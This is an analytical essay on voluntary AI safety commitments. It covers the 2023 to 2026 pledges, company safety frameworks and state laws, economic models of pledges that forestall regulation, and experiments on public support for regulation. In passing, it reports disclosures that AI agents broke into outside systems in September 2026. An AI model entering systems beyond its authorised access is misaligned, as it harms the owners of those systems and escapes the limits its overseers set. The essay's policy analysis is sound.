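# Voluntary AI Safety Commitments: Risk Reduction or a Way to Head Off Regulation?

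## Voluntary commitments, binding rules and how one can replace the other

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to take a safety measure that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, six AI executives signed one at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill for mandatory AI safeguards in the Senate by objecting to it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). People disagree about whether such promises, in AI and in older industries, reduce harm, delay or weaken laws that would have reduced it, or do both.

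### Terms

A commitment is voluntary if no authority can penalise a company for dropping it, even if a government drafted the text and hosted the signing. After its employees protested in 2018 against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the company removed the promise early in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. No regulator could fine Google for this because it had broken no rule.

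Binding regulation is a rule that a legislature or regulator makes and backs with a penalty for breaking it. The 2026 accord is voluntary by this definition. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

Codification turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty. This has already happened to the *safety framework*, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies wrote the first frameworks without any law requiring them. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, now requires every large developer of frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has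 nearly the same text, with penalties of up to three million dollars for repeat violations, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California's maximum is one million dollars for each violation of a company's own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework.

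Writers on this subject use "preemption" for two unrelated things. Political scientists and economists often mean that a voluntary measure makes a law less likely, later or weaker, which is more clearly called *forestalling*. Lawyers mean the rule by which a US federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, which is *legal preemption*. A bill can preempt state laws in the legal sense while creating new binding duties. In September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A voluntary accord can only influence what legislators decide to do. It cannot override a California statute, because that generally takes an act of Congress.

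*User-responsibility messaging* covers the warnings, terms of use, campaigns and legal arguments that make the user responsible for avoiding harm, such as the line under a chatbot's answer advising the user to check it. These messages raise the same question as voluntary commitments because both answer a demand for law by pointing to good conduct, the user's in one case and the company's in the other. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a 2023 pledge, contains traces of both. Its signatories promise to report their models' limitations and unsuitable uses so that users understand them, and its preamble adds that AI actors have "different responsibilities depending on their roles". Reports on limitations can help users avoid mistakes, but a company can also cite them later to argue that a user had fair warning.

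### The main AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

- **21 July 2023, White House.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of promises to the Biden administration. They included red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and marking AI-generated audio and images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) puts the number of companies that had joined by the end of the year at fifteen.
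- **21 May 2024, Seoul.** Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the main promise: developers that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France. More companies had joined by February 2025.
- **2023 to 2025, company safety frameworks.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 brought theirs out around the Paris summit of February 2025. A later edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, covers twelve. Among their shared parts are capability thresholds and conditions for halting a model's deployment.
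- **29 September 2026, White House.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on internal controls and outside audits. In December they accepted deadlines for it, the earliest on 31 December 2026, and the pledges stayed voluntary, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

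Governments have brokered other voluntary commitments, including a G7 code of conduct, a Canadian code and a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse.

These commitments differ in breadth (the share of the industry that joins) and depth (how far they go beyond existing law). Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six companies of 2026. The 2023 promises about particular models covered only future ones. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* quotes the July wording, which applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The version in the White House archive sets the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model, so a company behind the leaders would come under the promise sooner.

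### What the 2023 pledge says about its own end

On paper, the voluntary commitments that companies made in 2023 were a temporary step towards regulation. The companies intended them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the same preamble describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime".

The companies said only that they intended to keep the pledge until regulation covered the same subject, which is weaker than promising to do so. The condition doesn't specify how strict the regulation must be, so a light disclosure rule would end the pledge as surely as a strict licensing regime. It is also unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 would count. The pledge sets no date for regulation and doesn't commit its signatories to support any, so a company could keep every promise in it while lobbying against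 each bill that would have replaced it.

The signatories of the 2026 accord expected less of the law, saying only that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted by Rugaber and colleagues.

### One pledge can do both

A voluntary commitment can both reduce risk and delay regulation. In an invented example, an industry causes 100 units of harm a year, a pledge would prevent 20 of them, and a law would prevent 50. Without the pledge, the law takes effect at the start of the third year and prevents 400 units over a decade. With the pledge, legislators wait, and the law takes effect at the start of the sixth year. The pledge prevents 20 units in each of the first five years and the law prevents 50 in each of the next five, for a total of 350. The pledge reduces harm in every year before the law takes effect, but total harm over the decade is 50 units higher because the law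 comes later.

If the delay had been one year instead of three, the total would have been 410 and the pledge would have been worth having. If no law was ever going to pass, the pledge's 200 units over the decade are a net gain. Whether the pledge was worthwhile therefore depends on how long the delay was and how strong the law would have been, neither of which can be learned from an audit of whether companies kept their word.

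### Conduct, law and intent

It helps to ask three things separately: whether companies' conduct changed, whether the law became weaker or later, and whether anyone intended that.

The evidence on conduct is a dated record of the tests companies ran, the reports they published and the releases they held back, before and after they signed. Researchers have scored signatories of the 2023 pledge against public evidence of this kind. Such a score can show that a company did what it promised, but the company might have done the same without promising. A commitment's *additionality* is the change it caused, which is usually smaller than compliance suggests. Three of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them. It may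 well have mattered for the others. Several frameworks appeared just as the deadline fell, which suggests the promise had an effect, though a company with a framework nearly ready might have picked the same week for the publicity. The effect of the 2026 accord is also hard to isolate, since some of its steps are things the companies already did in some form or had promised before.

Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign is an imperfect remedy, because careful companies are probably more likely to sign. Keeping a commitment also may not reduce harm, since a company can run every test it promised and learn nothing that makes its model safer.

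The most useful records for studying a pledge's effect on law are drafts, amendments, votes and the reasons legislators give. Researchers can also run experiments in which they tell only some people about a pledge, then ask everyone whether they want regulation. Nobody can directly observe the law that would have passed without the pledge, and the coincidence of 29 September is weak evidence of it. The bill's sponsor had asked for unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Another AI safety bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, failed in the same way about two weeks earlier, before anyone had signed the accord, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Duball gives other reasons for the absence of a federal law: the president opposed one and Congress was at an impasse. The accord did not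 create that impasse, but it may have made it easier to tolerate.

Timing also misleads more generally, because pledges and bills tend to appear together whether or not one affects the other. Companies offer pledges when they think a binding rule is likely to pass if they do nothing. This perceived likelihood is the *regulatory threat*, and the events that raise it also lead to bills. In September 2026, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and disclosures showed that AI agents had broken into outside systems. Lau, Frame and colleagues describe in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) how voluntary measures and attempts at legislation both followed within weeks.

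Showing that a company intended to forestall a law takes different evidence from showing that it did, since a company can forestall a law without meaning to, or try and fail. The best sources are internal memos, minutes and testimony under oath, followed by lobbying records that can be compared with public statements. Public statements alone are weak evidence of intent. After the signing in 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start", which he could have said whether he expected a law to follow or hoped that legislators would wait. A useful comparison is with what the same company offered in a year or country where no bill was in prospect. Even if a memo recommends a pledge as a way to hold off legislation, the motive is mixed if the company's engineers had already been asking for the same measure.

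Governments may also intend voluntary commitments to precede regulation or to replace it. The text of the pledge that the Biden administration obtained anticipated regulation. On the day of his accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. His own policy was for companies to police themselves in place of a law, whatever the six companies wanted.

### Building block or blocker

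Soon after the first White House pledge, Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research organisation GovAI, said it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation of AI". Most later arguments about voluntary commitments take one of these two positions.

Wildeford describes how voluntary commitments can serve as building blocks for binding rules. Individual companies first adopt internal policies, governments combine these into broad shared goals, and companies learn by trial which measures work. Those measures become best practice, and if too few companies follow it, legislators write it into law, perhaps with additions. In aviation, airlines adopted safety standards through their associations, and federal rules later built on them. Voluntary practices can also gain legal force through the courts, because judges often consider what a company's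 peers do when deciding whether it was negligent. On this view, an early pledge gives legislators evidence that a rule is workable, which they would otherwise have to guess. Wildeford doubts that this process is fast enough for AI, since aviation had decades, and expects competition to push companies to cut corners unless binding rules eventually hold them all to the same standard.

Voluntary commitments may also delay or weaken regulation. Once companies have promised to act, legislators have a reason to wait, and public attention may move on. Meanwhile, the promises themselves may weaken. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, rates the leading laboratories' commitments as failing on accountability. It notes that the companies revise them unilaterally, and that when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive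 to follow.

If pledges are building blocks for regulation, later laws should borrow from them and should pass sooner, or work better, than laws on issues where no pledge came first. If they are blockers, bills should lose support after a pledge, and legislators should cite the pledge when they vote against them. A pledge may also have no effect on legislation. SB 53 is hard to classify. It turned a voluntary practice into a duty backed by fines, as the building-block view predicts, but it also lets each company write the framework to which the state will hold it. That is a gain compared with no law, but a concession compared with a law that set the safety thresholds itself. Which reading is right depends on the law California would have passed if companies had never written frameworks.

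A more direct test is how a company responds to a bill that would make its existing promises compulsory. A company that keeps its promises already bears most of the cost, and the bill would make its rivals bear it too. It might still object to the size of the penalties or to vague drafting. But opposing the duty itself is much harder to reconcile with the idea that voluntary commitments are a building block for binding rules.

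## Economic models of firms that regulate themselves under threat of law

Economists were modelling voluntary commitments by the 1990s, mostly with polluters in mind. In most of these models a firm gives up some profit now because it expects a law to cost it more later. Economists can use the models to work out when forestalling a law helps the public and when it hurts, but not to find out how often pledges have forestalled laws.

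### Why campaigners might settle for a pledge

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out a game with three steps:

1. Firms choose how far to cut their pollution voluntarily.
2. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to organise for a law. Organising costs them time and money whether or not they succeed.
3. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends. If they stay at home, there is no law and the voluntary cut stands.

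Firms reason backwards from the last step. A campaign is worthwhile for citizens only if the law would improve matters enough, and a law would add less if the firms were already cleaner. The firms therefore find the smallest voluntary cut in pollution that would make a campaign not worthwhile, and they make it if it costs less than they would expect to lose in the political fight. If organising costs so much that citizens would never campaign, the firms do nothing.

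Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, reduce this to one formula. An environmental group can pay *k* to campaign for a law that would require a cut of *M* and would pass with probability *ρ*. If firms have already cut *V*, the campaign adds *ρ*(*M* − *V*) on average, and the group stays at home once that is no more than *k*. The smallest pledge that stops the campaign is therefore

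*V* = *M* − *k*/*ρ*

Suppose the law would require a cut of 50 units, each worth 1 to the group, and the group's campaign for it would cost 10 and have a 90% chance of success. Firms can then prevent the campaign by voluntarily cutting about 39 units. In the model, the cost of a cut rises with the square of its size, so this costs them about 15, compared with an expected 22.5 if they wait for the law. The group gets 39 from the pledge, compared with an expected 35 from the campaign (45 on average, minus the 10 it would spend).

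Both sides are better off, even though pollution falls by less than it would have on average with a campaign. The group gains because it no longer has to run the campaign. Anyone who suffers from the pollution but would not have paid for the campaign is worse off.

The group itself cannot end up worse off, because it could still campaign after the pledge and would still have the voluntary cut if the bill failed. This reasoning holds only if citizens can see what the firms have done and judge its worth, and if the campaigners want what the wider public wants. The firms must also act together and be unable to undo the cut once the threat of legislation has passed (Lyon and Maxwell treat it as an irreversible investment).

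Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the regulatory threat and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. That supports the theory's claim that a threat produces voluntary cuts, but it doesn't show that the cuts then kept anyone from campaigning. Membership is also a rough measure, since places with many conservationists may have customers and employees who press firms directly. Firms may also cut pollution because waste is expensive, which Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* lists as one explanation for the growth of voluntary programmes.

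Many scholars have concluded that voluntary measures work best under a strong threat, a view that Segerson (2018) discusses in the review *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*. In Lyon and Maxwell's formula, however, voluntary cuts do not rise steadily with the threat. An example keeps the law at 50 units and lowers the campaign's cost to 5. If the bill has a 15% chance of passing, firms can cheaply stop the campaign by cutting 17 units. At 50%, they would need to cut 40 units, which costs more than risking the bill, so they do nothing. At 90%, the law is so likely that a cut of 44 units is worth making. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue moving up the political agenda could therefore produce an early round of pledges, then a quiet period, then a second round when a law is close.

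Uncertainty about how easily campaigners can organise can also raise or lower the firms' best cut. In Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, more uncertainty raised it from 32 units to 37 when organising costs were high and lowered it from 45 to 39 when they were low. A pledge is therefore poor evidence that the companies making it expected a law soon.

### What a firm will agree to

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, replace the campaigners with a regulator who negotiates with the firm. If the talks fail, a legislature may impose a law. The firm will accept any pledge that costs no more than the law's expected cost, which is what the law would cost the firm multiplied by the probability that it passes. If the law would cost 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, the firm will pay up to 40 to avoid it. The regulator will accept any pledge worth at least as much to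 the public as a 40% chance of the law.

The 1997 working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* shows that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that both the firm and the regulator would accept. The firm generally pledges more when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the pledge can reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

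Bargaining power determines where the agreement falls between the two limits. A government that can make a final offer can push the firm close to 40. A government with little bargaining power gets a pledge worth barely more to the public than the chance of a law, and the firm keeps nearly all the savings. When a law has only a 5% chance of passing, the lower limit is very low, so a shallow pledge can count as an improvement for both sides.

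*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models a case in which governments turn to weak voluntary programmes because political opposition has made a tax impossible.

The official negotiating an agreement may also have different goals from the public. Hansen (1997) could not rule out agreements that both raise firms' costs and reduce social welfare. An effective legislative veto reduces that risk but does not eliminate it.

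### A worked example

Suppose a proposed law has a 0.4 probability of passing, and would cost firms 100 and prevent 200 of harm. A pledge would cut that probability to 0.1, and the law would replace the pledge if it passed anyway. The firms can choose between a shallow pledge and a deeper one.

| | Firms' expected cost | Public's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.4 × 100 = **40** | 0.4 × 200 = **80** |
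| Shallow pledge (cost 10, benefit 30) | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = **19** | 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 30 = **47** |
| Deeper pledge (cost 25, benefit 90) | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 25 = **32.5** | 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 90 = **101** |

The shallow pledge prevents harm, but the public still loses 33 because it gives up most of its chance of a much better law. With the deeper pledge, the public gains 21 and the firms save 7.5.

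With these probabilities, a pledge helps the public only if it prevents more than about 67 units of harm, and it helps firms only if it costs them less than about 33. The law prevents 2 units of harm per unit of cost. A pledge with the same ratio could not benefit both sides, since one costing 33 would prevent only 67. The deeper pledge can benefit both because it prevents 3.6 units of harm per unit of cost. A pledge can achieve a better ratio than the law if firms are free to choose their own methods, or if the first cuts in harm are much easier than the later ones. Avoiding campaign costs can also make a deal possible, but the example leaves them out.

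Firms prefer the shallow pledge, which costs them 19 instead of 32.5. They will offer the deeper one only if the shallow one does less to stop the law. If legislators recognised that the pledge was shallow, and it lowered the probability of the law only to 0.35, the firms' expected cost would be 41.5, which is worse than offering nothing. The firms' choice therefore depends largely on whether legislators can tell a shallow pledge from a deep one, as they can in the model of Maxwell and colleagues.

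### Pledges that nobody can enforce

The example also assumes that firms keep their commitments. If they don't, a regulator can usually only go back to the legislature. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models this problem.

A polluter that breaks its pledge faces the cost of the law only later, and firms give less weight to later costs. It keeps the pledge only if doing so costs less than the discounted cost of the law, including what it would spend on lobbying. If keeping the pledge costs more, the polluter still signs, because signing postpones the law. In Glachant's model a polluter gains from signing any pledge, however ambitious, so nobody can tell from a signature whether the firm means to comply.

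The law in this model is imperfect too, because the polluter can lobby to weaken it. Let *λ* be the weight that the key legislator gives to public welfare, with the rest going to campaign contributions, and let *δ* be what a cost of 1 in the future is worth to the polluter today. Call the cut that would be best for society 1. With the quadratic costs that Glachant uses, and a regulator who knows how patient the polluter is, the two options work out as follows:

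- The law requires a cut of *λ*.
- The deepest pledge that the polluter will keep is √(*λδ*).

The pledge is better than the law whenever *δ* is larger than *λ*. Suppose *δ* is 0.8. If *λ* is 0.5, the law achieves 50% of the best cut and the pledge 63%. If *λ* is 0.9, so that lobbying has little influence, the law achieves 90% and the pledge 85%. The published article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), has the same pattern. Unenforceable agreements can be better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily.

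This is a limited defence of unenforceable pledges. A legislature that gives in to lobbyists also poses a weak threat, which supports only a shallow pledge. With *λ* at 0.1, the pledge achieves 28% of the best cut, well above the law's 10% but still poor.

Glachant's result also requires that the law can still be passed after a breach. Suppose public attention has moved on by then and the chance of passing the law is one in four. The polluter's expected penalty then falls to a quarter of what it was. In the case where the pledge had achieved 63%, the polluter will now keep a pledge of at most 32%, well below the 50% that the law would have achieved at the start.

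*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models AI developers racing for dominance, and penalties matter as much in this model. Punishing risk-taking regardless of circumstances can lead to bad outcomes. Letting developers choose whether to commit leads to good ones, provided that other developers or an institution punish those who break their commitments. But a commitment that an institution can punish is already close to binding regulation, so the result offers little support for pledges without penalties.

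### Leaders who want their rivals bound

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) considers a firm that wants regulation, unlike the firms in the models discussed so far. Two competing firms know whether a cleaner technology is cheap or expensive, but the government doesn't. One firm can use the technology at lower cost than the other. The government would require the technology if it knew it was cheap, but it currently overestimates the cost. If the more efficient firm adopts the technology early, at some cost to its profits, the government may conclude that compliance is affordable and pass the law. The early adopter then recovers its losses because the law raises its rival's costs more than its own.

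In one of Denicolò's numerical cases, the technology costs the leader nothing extra but costs the rival a quarter of the highest price any buyer would pay. The firms earn equal profits before the law, and afterwards the leader's profit is 56% higher and the rival's is 75% lower. The leader would gain from the law even if the technology were expensive for both firms, so the government has no reason to believe the leader if it merely announces that compliance is cheap, whereas adopting the technology early is more convincing because it costs something.

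Denicolò describes the conditions for this outcome as restrictive. The leader must gain from the law even though its own costs may rise, and it must care enough about later profits to accept a loss first. The law must be worth having only if compliance is cheap, and the government must be unwilling to pass it without new evidence. If later profits are large enough, a leader that finds the technology expensive will sometimes adopt it anyway to make the government think it is cheap, and the government may then pass a law that does more harm than good. In another version of the model, the law protects an established firm by making it unprofitable for a newcomer to enter the market.

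California's gasoline rules of 1992 fit this description. The industry association opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base its standards on it. Denicolò cites a case study by Brown that found the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. Similarly, DuPont left an alliance of producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and began lobbying for stricter limits. It held patents on the substitutes and gained considerable market power when the limits came.

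A leader may also want a law because pledges invite free-riding. If a pledge forestalls a law, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did not join. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement among several firms less likely. A law would make the free-riders bear the costs too, which is one possible reason AI companies have publicly called for regulation.

A company trying to forestall a law and a company trying to bring one about may make the same pledge, so their response to a bill is better evidence of their aims than the pledge is. A law may follow a pledge because the pledge signalled low costs, but Denicolò notes that the firms could also have tried to stop the law and failed, or succeeded in weakening it.

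A law that raises rivals' costs can still benefit the public. In Denicolò's model, if only a leader with low costs finds it worthwhile to send the signal, the government passes the law exactly when the public benefits from it, and the leader profits too.

### What the models leave out

These models make assumptions about how people react to a pledge. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes were enough to make voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict rules. Those programmes are closer to the shallow pledge in the worked example than to the deeper one.

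The alternative to a pledge could also be any of several policies, with different costs and benefits. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, found that whether self-regulation improves social welfare depends on which policy instruments the regulator has. Some laws may be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general AI system and a company that adapts the system for a particular use. If a rule demands less safety than the developer would have provided without it, the developer may then do only what the rule requires. Forestalling a law with that effect would not harm the public.

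Rare and irreversible harms change the calculation more. In the pollution models, citizens know how much firms have cut. But if a pledge is meant to reduce a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster, there is a 99% chance that a decade will pass without one even if the pledge does nothing, so the public can't judge from experience how much the pledge reduces the risk. The only penalty in Glachant's model, passing the law after a breach, also loses much of its value if the disaster itself reveals the breach.

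A small risk can also reverse the result for the deeper pledge in the worked example. Suppose the law would prevent a rare disaster as well as the 200 of ordinary harm, but the pledge would not. The pledge gives the public an extra 21 but lowers the chance of getting the law by 0.3, so the public is worse off if the expected loss from the disaster is more than 70. If the disaster would cause 100,000 of harm, the expected loss passes 70 once its probability is above about 1 in 1,400.

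Even when no law is likely, an industry has its own reasons to prevent a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could destroy public trust in all frontier AI companies and bring on a new "AI winter". But each company has an incentive to let the others pay for prevention. The paper proposes a well-designed insurance mandate, which could effectively force companies to take part in self-regulation, with the insurer as the central body.

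## Experiments and polls on whether pledges weaken support for regulation

Several models of self-regulation assume that people learn of a pledge and then decide whether a law is still worth fighting for. Researchers have tested this assumption by telling people about a voluntary measure and asking how strongly they support a law on the same subject. Most of these experiments concern the environment. Pledges reduced support for the law considerably in some experiments, but made almost no difference or even increased support in others.

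### Pledges by a whole industry

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz reported the largest falls in support in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked about six environmental issues, including plastic food packaging and neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that harm bees. Respondents rated their support for strict regulation from 0 to 100, then rated it again after reading scenarios in which firms adopted voluntary programmes of varying breadth and depth.

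One group was 2,374 people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation. Their average support started at 69. It fell by 20 points when every firm in the industry joined a deep programme, by 14 when every firm joined a shallow one, and by just 2 or 3 when only half the firms joined. Among 1,708 members of the general public, support started at 50 and fell by 10 or 11 points, whether the programme was deep or shallow.

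An industry-wide but shallow programme therefore had 70% of a deep one's effect on the conservationists, and the same effect as a deep one on the public. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, citizens judge how far firms have gone and campaign accordingly, so firms have to offer something substantial. These results suggest that most people don't judge depth well. A company that wanted to reduce public demand for a law would do better to recruit the last few firms than to promise more.

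In a survey by Malhotra and his colleagues, government officials also became less inclined to seek strict rules. Officials help write the rules, so a change in their views could matter even if voters never heard of the pledge.

The design probably overstates the effect pledges would have in politics. People who rate the same law twice, with new information in between, may guess that the researchers expect a different answer. The scenarios also told respondents plainly what firms were doing, whereas in a real dispute campaigners would argue that the programme was inadequate. The conservationists did not turn against regulation, as their support after a broad and deep pledge was 49, about where the public's had started.

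### Pledges by one company

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered how a company's announcement that it was adopting a practice might affect support for a law requiring it. People might think companies were already dealing with the problem and support the law less, or the announcement might alert them to a problem that needed a law. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, they found that an announcement could raise support for such a law, though the effect differed with people's political orientation.

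Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe an earlier result of this kind as a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. They then ran two studies of their own with more than 2,800 Americans, registering their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later.

The first study concerned Coca-Cola and proposed laws requiring a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Only some participants learned about the company's pledges on plastic waste. Some also learned that the company supported such a bill, and others that it opposed one. Coca-Cola had done both, in different places. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They improved people's view of the company's morality and credibility but did not make its position on the bill more persuasive.

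In the second study, Kim and colleagues tried to give a pledge the best chance of changing opinion. They chose the insecticides for which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect, partly because few people have firm views about them. Some participants read real marketing material from Walmart, with support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and everyone read arguments against regulation. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who read about Walmart than among those who did not. When the researchers compared each person's answers before and after, the increase was about 5 points.

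Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide pledge. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the scenario, support fell by less than 2 points, and the result was only marginally significant.

A rise of 3 points was about one-seventh of a standard deviation, so a standard deviation was about 21 points. If opinions were equally spread out in the earlier study, the public's fall of 10 or 11 points was about half a standard deviation. The fall in the replication was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The two results differ greatly, and the newer one should reduce confidence that pledges have a large effect on the general public.

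This evidence has less bearing on campaigners, because Kim and colleagues recruited samples that represented the US population and did not repeat the test on people like the Audubon affiliates, whose support had fallen furthest. They also note that their studies provide little evidence on whether pledges help companies that lobby regulators directly, or persuade activists to campaign against firms instead of for laws.

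### What might reconcile the results

How much of the industry takes part explains some of the difference. If only Walmart stops selling an insecticide, other shops still sell it, and Walmart has shown that a retailer can manage without it. If every shop stops, a ban would change little. Malhotra and his colleagues found only a small fall in support for regulation when half the industry took part, so unsurprisingly one company's pledge does not reduce support. But the level of participation cannot explain why Kim and colleagues got such different results when they repeated the industry-wide test.

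The kind of law also matters. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice a company had just adopted, while Malhotra and his colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programmes. A company's switch to cage-free eggs makes a cage-free law look workable, but it might also make a stricter law seem unnecessary. If the same holds for AI, a promise to publish a safety framework could raise support for a law like California's SB 53, which requires one, while lowering support for a licensing regime. A poll that asked about only one of these laws would miss the effect on the other.

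Participants in the Walmart study who read about the company's efforts seem to have drawn two conclusions. They thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for regulation, and they thought someone was already fixing the problem, a belief associated with less support. The researchers randomised only what people read, so the study can't establish that these beliefs changed support. Still, the results suggest how the same pledge could help a law in one setting and hurt it in another. A company that makes a pledge while openly fighting a bill gives people no reason to think it is less likely to oppose regulation.

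The Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* reports a similar pattern. Reading about companies' climate efforts made American conservatives and moderates more supportive of action on climate change. It also made them less worried about the climate, which reduced their support for government policies, and the two effects cancelled out. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when people's views have changed.

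A pledge's credibility may matter more than its depth. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of 1,564 people in Switzerland, where voters faced a referendum on how Swiss firms behave in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives reduced that support, but only credible ones reduced it substantially. NRP 73 (2021), a Swiss research programme to which the same group contributed, adds that support for regulation is unlikely to change if critics accuse the companies of greenwashing.

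This is hard to reconcile with the American public's indifference to depth, unless people judge a promise's sincerity separately from how much it would achieve. The outside audits and deadlines in the 2026 White House accord may make it more believable without requiring much more of the companies. If the Swiss result applies to AI, those features would also make the accord more likely to reduce support for a law.

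The public would not necessarily be wrong to respond this way, because people have good reason to want a law less if a pledge solves most of the problem. The problem arises when support falls by more than the pledge deserves, as the equal response to deep and shallow programmes suggests. The Swiss researchers also found that people would give policymakers substantial powers alongside voluntary schemes, including public reporting and early triggers for regulation. Under such an arrangement, a pledge could begin immediately without leaving the later law to another political fight.

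### Defaults, household habits and carbon taxes

Asking individuals to solve a problem could weaken support for regulation, just as a company's pledge could. The relevant experiments mostly concern climate policy, where cheaper measures aimed at households are an alternative to a carbon tax.

One such measure is a green default, which signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. In an experiment with 201 people, 70% supported a carbon tax when the only alternative was to do nothing. When participants could also choose the default, only 55% supported the tax, even though they could choose both. In a larger follow-up, support fell from 72% to 63%, or from 46% to 38% when the description emphasised what the tax would cost people. Neither drop was statistically significant.

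A further experiment tested whether support fell because people dislike choosing two policies at once. Offering the green default lowered support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but offering a default for retirement savings left it at 44%. The loss of support therefore depended on the two policies addressing the same problem. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Of these graduates, 76% backed the tax if they considered it first and 59% if they considered the default first.

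The effect reversed when participants read accurate information that the default would do little to reduce total emissions. Of those participants, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who read about the default without that information. Support for the default barely changed. People can apparently favour both a small measure and a large one if they know how little the small one does. AI companies rarely estimate how much risk a commitment would remove, so their critics would find it hard to provide equivalent information.

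Reminding people of how they already save energy can also reduce their support for a carbon tax. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes Seth Werfel's survey of about 12,000 people in Japan, where the government had encouraged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel gave half the respondents a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Those respondents were about 13% less likely to support a carbon tax than people who received no checklist.

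Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Opposition to government action rose most among those who ticked the most boxes. A list with a single, very easy action had no effect, but ticking a box to say that recycling was important made people 15% less likely to support the tax. That effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. His article, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), attributes the pattern to a feeling that people have made enough progress. Another possible explanation is that the checklist made people feel virtuous, but his test of that was inconclusive.

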